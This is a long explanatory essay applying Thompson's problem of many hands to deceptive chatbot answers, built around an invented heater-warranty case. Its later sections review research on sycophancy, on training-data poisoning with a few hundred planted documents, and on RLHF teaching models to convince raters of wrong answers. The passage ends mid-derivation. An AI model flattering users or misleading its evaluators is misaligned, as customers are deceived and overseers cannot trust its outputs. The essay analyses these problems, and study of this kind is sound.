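# The problem of many hands in deceptive AI outputs

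## Thompson's problem and the chain behind an AI answer

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed in different ways. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, writing about government officials, and writers on organisations, engineering and computing have since taken it up. Chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, raise the problem in a new setting. When a chatbot misleads someone, many people have helped shape its answer, and each can blame the others with some justification. They include the people who wrote the training text, those who selected it, paid raters, the developer's staff, the business that put the chatbot on its website, and often the person who asked.

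### Thompson's statement of the problem

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one official in a modern state because many officials contribute in many ways to its decisions and policies. Other philosophers had begun to apply moral principles to public life, but they were preoccupied with "dirty hands", the possibility that office may require acts that would be wrong in private. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of the essay, objects that they pictured an official who gathers the facts and carries out the decision alone, which is rarely how government works. Thompson also thought that ascribing responsibility was difficult "even in principle", and not only when evidence is missing. Even with a complete record of who did what, an investigator would still have to work out who was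 at fault for the result.

Thompson held that the two common answers both "distort the notion of responsibility". The hierarchical answer blames the official at the top, while the collective answer blames everyone involved, or the body as a whole.

Blaming the top official is often more lenient than it looks. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes the familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences, and thereby cuts short the search for the people who made the mistakes. Blaming the top official can also be unfair, because superiors control their subordinates imperfectly. Wikisum's *Thompson*, an anonymous set of student notes on the 1980 article, lists this imperfect control among the objections to the model.

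Collective blame fails in another way. If only the organisation is responsible, Thompson argues, then its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each one did. An official who fought a bad policy is judged the same as the one who drafted it. Collective blame also still involves individuals, because individual members suffer the consequences and individual officials have to carry out the reforms. Thompson objected to holding *only* organisations responsible, not to fining or condemning them.

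Thompson's own answer was personal responsibility, based on a causal criterion and a volitional one. He states them most fully in *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), where a person is morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their actions or omissions are a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The causal criterion is easy to meet. In its standard form, a person meets it if the outcome would not have happened but for what they did, and Thompson loosens this for cases in which someone else would have done the same. Meeting the criterion makes a person one causal factor among many. Singling someone out as an important cause requires a further judgment about what others could expect of a person in that position. In Thompson's example, an oil company executive's failures may have contributed less to a disaster than the actions of the workers on the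 rig, but the executive still counts among the most important causes if those failures were a dereliction of duty.

A person meets the volitional criterion if they could have done otherwise. Unlike the causal criterion, it comes in degrees. Each criterion has its own excuses, which Thompson examined at length. He also held that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of the compensation.

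Whether individuals can be identified as causes depends heavily on how one describes the outcome. Perhaps no individual passes a strict causal test for the environmental harm from a huge oil spill, but some may pass it for the failure to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Thompson concedes that this approach has limits, because the harm from a large disaster can exceed the combined harm that one could fairly attribute to the individuals involved. He therefore later turned to duties to redesign organisations.

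### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Thompson's officials worked for the same government, but computing brought in contributors who worked for different firms and had never met. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three of their deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, and ignored them. The investigators found it hard to blame a single person, because any one person's negligence might not have been fatal without the others'.

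Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied Thompson's problem to computing in 1996. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that a person is to blame for a harm when they caused it through faulty action. On her view, people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harms for which they are to blame. She worried that in a society run on computers nobody would step forward, sometimes out of real puzzlement and sometimes out of evasion. She named four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers for machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data.

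When many hands contribute to a system, the most visible cause of a mishap is often far from the decision behind it. In 1996 Nissenbaum was writing about companies in which no single person answers for every development decision, engineers who each write one module, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may itself be at fault. Machine learning adds a long pipeline, from framing the task and choosing the data through training and evaluation to monitoring after release, with different people at each stage. Firms also build products on models that other firms have trained, so a single component may already be the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless consider tracing harms through such a chain a technical challenge that people can meet.

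"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability because programmers treat them as a natural hazard. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since any statistical system makes some errors. In their 2022 paper, Cooper and colleagues imagine software for detecting skin cancer with a tested accuracy of 94 percent. If it performs as promised, its developers can call every missed tumour an expected error. They can also make the software a scapegoat by attributing the misses to its guaranteed error rate, although people decided what error rate was good enough. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal role but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues add that companies can also make a scapegoat of the user by attributing a failure to misuse when the interface or the instructions invited that use.

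Ownership without liability arises from law and business practice. Companies claim strong property rights in their software while disclaiming liability in their terms of service, and some refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy.

Whether an error, including a misleading answer, counts as inevitable depends partly on what people demand, and not only on the nature of the software. Cooper and colleagues give the example of discriminatory outputs. Researchers could have classed these as "bugs" or attributed them to inherent properties of the models. Many instead demanded that model builders eliminate the problem, and a field of research on fairness grew from that demand.

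### How a chatbot's answer comes about

The 2022 paper's pipeline does not include raters or a shop's instructions to its bot, both of which matter a great deal for chatbots. Six groups contribute to an answer, in roughly the following order.

The chain begins with text authors, who write the web pages, forum posts, books and product listings that end up in the training data, usually years earlier and for their own purposes. This group could be defined very broadly. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* raises the possibility that, when a bias is part of a language such as English, responsibility extends to the whole community of its speakers, including past speakers.

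Data curators then decide which text to collect, which documents to discard and how much weight to give each kind of text. The training team uses the remaining text for pre-training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly, whether or not the continuation is true.

Next, the developer or a contractor pays raters to compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. No one could rate every possible answer, so the training team uses the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. During tuning, the chatbot model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot model to produce answers more like the high-scoring ones. The raters' preferences therefore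 influence answers that no rater saw. The training team sets the objective for this process, tests the resulting model and approves its release.

After release, a business called the operator builds the model into a product. The operator writes standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which the software places before every conversation. It may also connect the model to web search or a document store, and a text author can then contribute again if the software retrieves a page they wrote for that answer. Finally, the wording of the user's question shapes the answer too.

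The list of six does not include the chatbot model or the reward model. They are among the causes of the answer in the same way that the bullet in Nissenbaum's example is among the causes of a death, and people built and trained both models.

Actual chains are messier, and several operators may stand between the developer and the user. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models them as networks with arrows from supplier to customer, and shows that a base model supplier's design choices affect the products others build on it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single entity controls the whole chain, and the operators who adapt a model to the setting where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer.

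Like control, knowledge is divided among the organisations in the chain. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports from a review of empirical studies that developers of general-purpose models may lack data on real users, while the businesses building on those models may know little about how the developer designed them. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add a system prompt and can see only the one it added. If the model's behaviour goes wrong, that organisation can't tell whether the cause is its own prompt, another organisation's, or the combination.

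People in such an arrangement narrow what they take responsibility for. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed engineers about this in a 2023 study, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sums up the pattern by saying that people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. This behavior isn't necessarily justified. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) also divides responsibility among developers, deploying institutions and users, but it denies that spreading responsibility dilutes it or that everyone bears it equally.

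### The warranty case

An invented example shows how the six contributors shape one answer. A shop that sells heaters online has a chatbot on its website. A customer looking at a heater with a two-year warranty types, "it has ten years, right?", and the chatbot confirms a ten-year warranty.

| Contributor | Part in the warranty case |
|---|---|
| Text authors | Sellers wrote posts that exaggerated the warranties on their goods |
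| Data curators | They kept those posts in the training text |
| Raters | They favoured reassuring answers |
| Training team | It released the model without testing its claims about products |
| Operator | The shop instructed the bot to reassure hesitant buyers |
| User | The customer asked a question that already contained the wrong figure |

Nobody listed in the table told this customer that this heater has a ten-year warranty. The sellers made exaggerated claims, but to other people. Some of the remaining contributions look harmless on their own. A reassuring answer is often correct, and a shop may reasonably want to put nervous buyers at ease.

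Thompson's advice about describing the outcome applies here. "The customer came away with a false belief" involves all six and does little to settle who is responsible. "A developer released a model whose product claims nobody had tested" points to one team and one decision. "A shop told its bot to reassure people" does too, although it sounds much less like a wrong until one asks what the shop had done to make sure the reassurance would be true.

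### Lies, errors and deceptive outputs

To say that the chatbot lied about the warranty, in the ordinary sense, is to say that it believed its statement was false and meant the hearer to accept it. Some researchers keep that requirement for AI. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), for instance, defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The heater answer fits that definition only if the model has something like a belief about the warranty and something like a purpose in misstating it, and the facts of the case establish neither.

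Other researchers define deception by its effects. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a widely used definition by Peter Park and colleagues: the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the AI to have beliefs or goals. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves out intention, because the field hasn't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. The paper borrows its approach from researchers who study animal behaviour, who face the same difficulty.

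A deceptive output is an AI statement that leads a user to a false belief and arises from a tendency to mislead, whether or not anyone intended it. A one-off error does not arise from such a tendency. Suppose someone asked the shop's bot about a hundred products and found a few wrong warranty periods. If some were too long and some too short, with no pattern, they would be errors. If nearly all were too long, and the longest came when the question hinted at the figure the user hoped for, the bot would have a tendency to mislead, as in the warranty case. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) lists two sources of deceptive tendencies that researchers have proposed, badly specified objectives and deceptive content in the training data. Both contributed to the heater answer.

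*AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes deception from hallucination, its term for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, but the two can overlap. A single made-up figure can be both if it is unfaithful to the shop's own product page and also skewed in the same direction as the model's answers usually are. One answer is seldom enough to tell whether the model's output is deceptive, so an investigator would have to look at many.

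Not everyone agrees that deception can be unintentional. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws on an account in which deception requires an intention or goal, so someone who misleads by accident causes a false belief but doesn't deceive. The philosopher Judith Simon defends the wider usage in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. She argues that the harm can be the same without intent, that outsiders often can't tell whether there was any, and that dropping the requirement makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She concedes that the wider usage blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake.

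Her first two reasons are good ones. The third is risky in an inquiry into who is to blame, because the choice of a word would then partly settle whether anyone is at fault. It is safer to use "deceptive" to describe the output and the tendency that produced it, and to leave open whether any of the six contributors did wrong, since a deceptive output may have no blameworthy person behind it.

### Senses of responsibility

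Two people who seem to disagree about who was responsible for the heater answer may just be using "responsible" in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that discussions of computing often draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished several meanings of responsibility, including the responsibility that comes with a role and responsibility for causing something.

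Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, with or without fault. In the warranty case, all six contributors have it, including the customer if a neutral question would have drawn a different answer. Blameworthiness also requires that the person had no valid excuse. Thompson's volitional criterion applies to this requirement, so a contributor who is causally responsible can still be blameless.

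The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose account Cooper and colleagues adopt alongside Nissenbaum's, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as an oversight committee. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. The accountable party need not be the one who did wrong. For example, the shop may owe the customer an explanation simply because it is the only contributor the customer can reach.

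Legal liability is a duty in law to make good a loss, typically by paying compensation. It often follows blame, but under strict liability a court can order a business to pay without proof of fault. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms caused by many hands, because the victim would otherwise bear the loss.

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent some future state. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. A manager who joins the shop a week after the conversation still has to make sure that the next customer who asks about the heater reads "two years".

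## How the problem differs from other gaps in responsibility

If an investigator can't say who was responsible for the heater answer, someone may be responsible but hard to identify because the records are poor or the contributors are blaming each other. It may also be that nobody is responsible. Better records would help identify someone only in the first case. Thompson's phrase covers both, since it describes a difficulty in identifying who is responsible. Some later writers reserve it for cases in which no individual is responsible.

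### Van de Poel's definition

Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist, Doorn and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands: Climate Change as an Example*, define the problem as a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility. On their account, whether a gap is problematic depends on why people distribute responsibility. When everyone acted well, a gap is not a problem if the aim is to blame only those who deserve it, but it is a problem if the aim is to protect the next customer.

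Van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart sharpened the definition in their 2015 book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They say the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not reasonable to hold any individual responsible for it. The book distinguishes five senses of responsibility and describes a version of the problem for each, so a single case can leave a gap in one sense and none in another. For example, the shop might owe the customer compensation even though nobody deserves blame.

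The 2015 definition requires a collective that could be responsible. The six contributors to the heater answer are an odd candidate because they have no common aim and most don't know that the others exist. The book allows for "occasional collections", people who have no common aim but could still reasonably be expected to organise themselves to avoid harm. The developer and the shop might qualify, because they do business with each other and could agree on who checks product claims. The sellers who wrote exaggerated posts years earlier could hardly have joined in. Thompson's wider sense suits chatbots better, because an investigator doesn't know at the start whether any individual is responsible.

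### Voids and fragments

Responsibility can also be fragmented, meaning that the people responsible for an outcome answer for different features of it. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees distinguish this from a responsibility void, in which people's combined actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible.

Their example of fragmentation is an economics department choosing between three candidates. Alice and Ben work on social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but is not responsible for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring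 a man, but not for it hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

These verdicts follow from three conditions. To be responsible, a person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong, must have contributed causally to the outcome, and must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Under the causal test that Braham and van Hees use, even the losing votes contributed to Ben's appointment.

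Responsibility for the heater answer could be fragmented in the same way. The training team may be responsible for releasing a model without testing its claims about products, and the shop for telling the bot to reassure people without giving it the facts. Each can truthfully deny being responsible for the whole answer, but this does not show that no one is responsible.

Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure with at least three possible outcomes can rule out both responsibility voids and fragmented responsibility only if one person, whom they call a dictator, can force any outcome whatever the others do. A developer could avoid both problems by giving one manager complete control over releases, but this would concentrate power and lose the benefit of other people's knowledge.

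The theorem does not imply that every shared decision goes wrong. One of the paper's abstract examples fits a release meeting where three people vote on whether to withdraw, delay or release a model. One vote to withdraw is enough to withdraw it. If nobody votes to withdraw, one vote to delay is enough to delay it, so the model is released only if all three vote for release. If they all do, each expecting the others to, all three are responsible for every feature of the result. If one votes to withdraw and the other two vote for release, the one who voted to withdraw is responsible for every feature of the withdrawal. The other two are responsible only for the fact that the meeting did not choose delay.

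Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because a void would let culpable managers escape responsibility after a corporate disaster. They admit that fragmentation has drawbacks. When people are responsible for different features, somebody has to judge which features matter more, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can contest that judgment.

### Three reviewers and a release that none of them wanted

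Suppose a developer lets three reviewers decide whether to release a chatbot model. They vote separately on whether the training data are clean, whether the model's test answers are honest, and whether its standing instructions are safe. Each condition needs a majority to pass, and the developer releases the model if all three pass.

| | Clean data | Honest test answers | Safe instructions | Reviewer's own view |
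|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Fails | Passes | Passes | Don't release |
| Second reviewer | Passes | Fails | Passes | Don't release |
| Third reviewer | Passes | Passes | Fails | Don't release |
| Majority | Passes | Passes | Passes | Release, under the rule |

Every reviewer thinks the model should not be released, but the board's vote releases it. The philosopher Philip Pettit discussed a case with this structure, in which the worker-owners of a firm vote on whether to take a pay cut to fund safety measures. Pettit concluded that no member is responsible for such a decision, because they all opposed it. But the group made the decision by its own procedure, and Pettit held that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. If he is right, the release leaves a responsibility void among the individual reviewers, but the review board is responsible.

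Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call conclusions of this kind "too quick". Each reviewer could have voted "fails" on all three conditions. If the first reviewer expects each colleague to pass or fail each condition independently, with even odds, then after the first reviewer's honest vote the model is released only if both colleagues pass the data (a chance of 1/4) and each of the other two conditions gets a pass from at least one of them (3/4 each). The chance of release is 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/64. In one of those nine cases both colleagues pass everything and would have released the model anyway, so the chance that the first reviewer's votes help to release it is 8/64, or one in eight. Failing all three conditions would have reduced that chance to zero. Every reviewer had a better alternative, so on this account all three are responsible for the release.

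Pettit and his critics therefore disagree about whether it is reasonable to vote against one's own opinion on a condition. Braham and van Hees think it often is. They call Pettit's case a "normative void" because it arises only if morality forbids such votes.

The objection to tactical voting has some force in a safety review. A reviewer who fails data they believe to be clean records a falsehood and may send the data team looking for a fault that doesn't exist. But reviewers usually have honest ways to object. Any of them could have asked for a vote on the release itself, or told the developer beforehand that they opposed it. The three would be free of responsibility for the release only if the rules left them no such option and required honest votes on each condition. Even then, the person who wrote the rules might be responsible for adopting a procedure that could lead to a model's release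 against everyone's judgment.

Responsibility for the three findings is fragmented, whatever one decides about the release. If the data were bad, two identifiable reviewers passed them and one did not.

Voids are harder to dismiss where there is no committee. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Each is responsible for where they went, but neither is responsible for the failed meeting, because neither had an option with a better chance of success. A shop and its chatbot supplier could fail to coordinate in the same way. The shop can put warranty periods in the product title or in a table, and the supplier can set the bot to read one or the other. If they choose differently, the bot finds no figure and makes one up. This would be a void if they had no way to coordinate. In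 practice, either could have emailed the other, and having that option makes them responsible for the made-up figure.

Braham and van Hees also describe epistemic voids, in which everyone acts on a false but justified belief. The heater answer might involve one if the training team had good reason to think the shop would supply the warranty terms, while the shop had good reason to think the developer had tested the bot's product claims. Braham and van Hees had earlier argued that the conditions for such voids are too peculiar to worry about, but in *Voids or Fragmentation* they find that argument unconvincing outside committees. Such mistakes are more likely among separate firms that know little of each other's work than in a committee in one room.

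### Gaps that can arise with a single maker

Most of the literature on AI and responsibility starts from a different problem. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can neither predict nor control what the machines do. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes one of Matthias's examples, in which a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters in use, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the wait. Matthias accepts this reply, but adds that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

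The argument does not depend on the number of people involved. An inventor who had designed, built, sold and installed the lift alone could give the same excuse. Conversely, the Therac-25 raised the problem of many hands without any machine learning. The remedies also differ, since keeping a record of who did what does not make a machine more predictable, and many people may still have worked on a predictable machine.

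A chatbot can raise both difficulties, but Matthias's argument fits the warranty case less well than the lift case, because unpredictability excuses people for a tendency only if they couldn't have discovered it. The training team could not have predicted the exact sentence the customer read. But before release, it could have asked the model several hundred questions containing a wrong figure and measured how often the model agreed. If the model's internal numbers then stayed fixed, the results would still have applied when the shop's customer used it.

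Critics such as Daniel Tigard think that many supposed gaps are accidents for which nobody should expect to find a culprit. Other supposed gaps may have one. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, and many philosophers saw her death as an example of a gap. The car's human driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The plea doesn't settle who was morally responsible for her death, but it is a reason to be cautious about saying that nobody was.

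Guido Löhr describes a "speech act responsibility gap". Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment to the person they are addressing. If they wrongly tell a friend that the bank opens on Sundays, and the friend makes the trip, they owe an apology or an excuse to the friend but not to strangers. A chatbot produces sentences that look like assertions, but it seems unable to owe anybody anything. Löhr thinks this gap arises even if Matthias's critics are right about cars and lifts.

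Several philosophers close this gap by treating the chatbot as a proxy that speaks on behalf of its makers or the company deploying it. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If a customer uses Amazon's assistant Alexa to order chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He then imagines a more advanced Alexa that keeps learning from its owner and wrongly says that the sun is shining. He argues that Amazon is responsible for selling a working product but does not vouch for that particular remark. Löhr sees two solutions, which are to extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots, as he prefers, or to accept that chatbots don't make assertions and that ordinary language has no words for what they do.

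The heater case is closer to the chocolate case than to the weather case. The shop put the bot on its own website to answer questions about its own goods, and the shop itself would have to honour a warranty. It is therefore reasonable to treat the bot as the shop's proxy, which gives the customer someone to complain to. That would settle who owes the customer a true answer, but not which of the contributors was at fault for the false one. Löhr's gap does not require many hands, since a chatbot built and run by one person could also produce it.

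Psychologists call it "diffusion of responsibility" when people feel less responsible, and so do less, because others could act too. The term describes a feeling, which can be mistaken. A tester who ignores a suspicious answer, assuming that a colleague will report it, may be just as much to blame as if they had worked alone. Diffusion can contribute to a deceptive output, for instance when each team relies on another to check it, but it can also occur when the person at fault is easy to identify.

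### Kiener's abundance

Maximilian Kiener draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulties. In *AI and Responsibility*, he argues that too many people are usually responsible for harm caused by AI, and that the trouble lies in dealing with so many in practice. His argument relies on a form of responsibility he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable in this sense if they caused a harm and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

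Kiener's main illustration is a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Most theories of answerability excuse the driver, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgment. Kiener thinks that the driver still owes the parents an answer. He should acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed. Dismissing the death as bad luck would add disrespect to the harm. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason people fail to satisfy remains as a reason to do the next best thing. He presents the argument as the best explanation of such cases and admits that it isn't conclusive.

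With an autonomous vehicle, the people who may have to answer for harm include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. In the warranty case, the training team and the shop could both have to answer if each had a duty to guard against misleading customers, even if both had been careful. It is less clear that the sellers would, because they had a duty not to mislead their own readers, and that duty may not extend to someone who used a different shop's bot years later.

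Kiener's view does not refute those who believe in voids, because he means something different by responsibility. Several people may owe an explanation for an answer even when nobody deserves blame for it. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that gaps can make it difficult to obtain compensation, or even an apology or explanation. Kiener's account identifies people who owe explanations and sometimes apologies, but it doesn't by itself establish who should pay compensation or who did wrong.

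### The argument for a void in the warranty case

The case for saying that nobody was responsible for the customer's false belief rests on four premises:

1. A person is responsible for the false belief only if they contributed to it and could reasonably have foreseen and avoided doing so.
2. No individual contributor could reasonably have foreseen and avoided contributing to it.
3. No group or firm among the contributors is responsible for it either.
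4. The chatbot is not responsible for it.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish a void in Braham and van Hees's sense, which concerns only individuals. The stronger conclusion, that nobody and nothing is responsible, requires all four premises.

| Author | Premise denied | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Kiener | 1, for answerability | People can owe an answer for harm that they could not foresee |
| Thompson | 2, in many cases | Some individuals are causes of the outcome and have no valid excuse |
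| Braham and van Hees | 2, in most committee decisions | Members usually had a reasonable alternative |
| Pettit | 3, where there is an organised group | A group can be responsible when no member is |
| Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart | 3, wherever their problem occurs | Their 2015 definition, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes it, requires a responsible collective |
| Löhr | 4, for assertions | It is better to widen the notion of responsibility than to deny that chatbots speak |

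Matthias is not in the table because his argument supports premise 2 for machines that learn. Pettit's denial of premise 3 applies only in part here, because the developer and the shop can each make decisions as organisations, but the whole chain of text authors, curators, raters, training team, shop and customer has no procedure for making decisions.

The second premise is the weakest because a single exception makes it false. The training team released the model without testing its claims about products. It needed to foresee only that some customers would include wrong figures in their questions, not this particular customer or heater. A defender of the void could answer that the team couldn't have known the warranty periods in a shop's catalogue. But the shop knew them and still told its bot to reassure buyers, so if the team is excused, the shop has more to answer for.

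## What each contributor adds to a deceptive output

Whether a contributor could have foreseen and avoided the heater answer depends partly on what that kind of contribution does to a model. Researchers have studied this mostly through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm what the user thinks at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic answer is deceptive when the user is wrong, as in the heater example. Most of the experiments used small open models, which researchers can examine stage by stage, rather than the much larger models that companies sell.

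### Text authors and data curators

A model can repeat a falsehood that is common in its training text, and so mislead people who have not hinted at any answer. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. Their explanation was that a model trained to predict text learns misconceptions along with everything else, and a larger model learns them better. They had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3, then a leading model, got them wrong, so the 58% figure is a poor guide to how often a model misleads people on ordinary matters.

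Researchers now use TruthfulQA largely as a source of questions for other experiments. Its questions have been public for five years, so a high score may only mean that a model has seen the answers. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used TruthfulQA to test 13 versions of models from five families, some just after pre-training and some after later stages. The later stages changed accuracy by up to 17 percentage points, compared with a few points on three other sets of questions. The people who train a model after pre-training therefore have considerable influence over whether it repeats what people wrote in its training text.

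A model can produce a deceptive output without anyone intending to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* distinguishes a model that repeats a misconception because it is the likely continuation from a model that favours a falsehood because it misleads. Thousands of people have repeated a popular misconception in writing, so the model would probably have learned it without any one person's text.

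Someone who writes text to influence a model can matter more than someone whose text just happens to be in the training data. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred planted documents could alter a model's behaviour, and that the number required hardly grew with the size of the model. The change they tested was harmless. Their result shows that a small group of writers can influence a model through its training data, but not that they could teach it to deceive customers about heaters.

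Models also learn deference from pre-training text. Yao and colleagues gave each model multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with an added line such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the line shifted the model's probabilities towards the suggested option. Every model fresh from pre-training shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2, one of the same five model families, the effect of a suggested answer appeared within the first few billion words and word-pieces of pre-training.

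A data curator could hardly filter out the text that teaches a model to go along with claims in its prompt. In most writing it makes sense to go along with what an expert has just said, and a model that ignored claims in its prompt would be useless for summarising a document. Curators can do more about false product claims, because they can identify and discard whole sites that publish them.

### What raters reward

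A rating records which answer a rater preferred but not why. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the reasons from helpfulness ratings published by Anthropic. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose an answer, but an answer that agreed with the user had an advantage over an equally truthful one that did not.

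Later work suggests that advantage is smaller and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared winning and losing answers in three collections of ratings, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and took account of whether the user's claim was valid. Winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Raters do nothing wrong when they reward a chatbot for confirming a true statement, but a problem arises if the reward model learns to score agreement highly without learning when it is warranted.

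Raters can also reward a false answer because they fail to notice that it is false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct, typically within three to ten minutes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for tuning with a reward model. After this tuning, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long stories and by 18% on programming tasks. This suggested that tuning had made the model better at convincing people without making it more accurate.

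The result on stories now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious bugs in the code. The reward model received the question and the competing answers but never the story. The chatbot model received the story, but cut so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. So the reward model could not reward correct answers, and the chatbot model could not learn to give them. When the critics fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not rerun the programming tasks, and they do not question the general idea that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

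The warranty case could go wrong in the same way as the faulty set-up. A rater who compares "yes, ten years" with "no, two years" without seeing the shop's product page can only reward what sounds right, just like a reward model that has never seen the story. The people who decided what to show the rater would then have contributed at least as much to the bad rating as the rater did.

### From a 60 to 40 preference to a flattering model

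A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the tuned model. Suppose raters compare two answers to the heater customer's question, a flattering one that confirms ten years and one that corrects the figure to two, and they prefer the flattering answer 60 times out of 100.

Developers commonly train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning:

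P(flattering answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is the flattering answer's score minus the correcting answer's score. Solving for it gives ln(P / (1 − P)). For a 60 to 40 preference, this is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so a reward model that fits the ratings perfectly scores the flattering answer about 0.41 higher.

The training software then adjusts the chatbot model to raise its average score. If nothing held it back, the best-scoring model would give the flattering answer every time. To prevent such extremes, the training team subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is a number β, which the team chooses, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the original model gave the flattering answer 20% of the time, and *p* is the proportion after tuning,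 the quantity to maximise is, apart from a constant:

*p* × gap − β × [*p* ln(*p* / 0.2) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / 0.8)]

The first term grows as the model flatters more, and the second grows as it departs from its starting point. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives the best compromise:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (0.2 / 0.8) × e^(gap/β)

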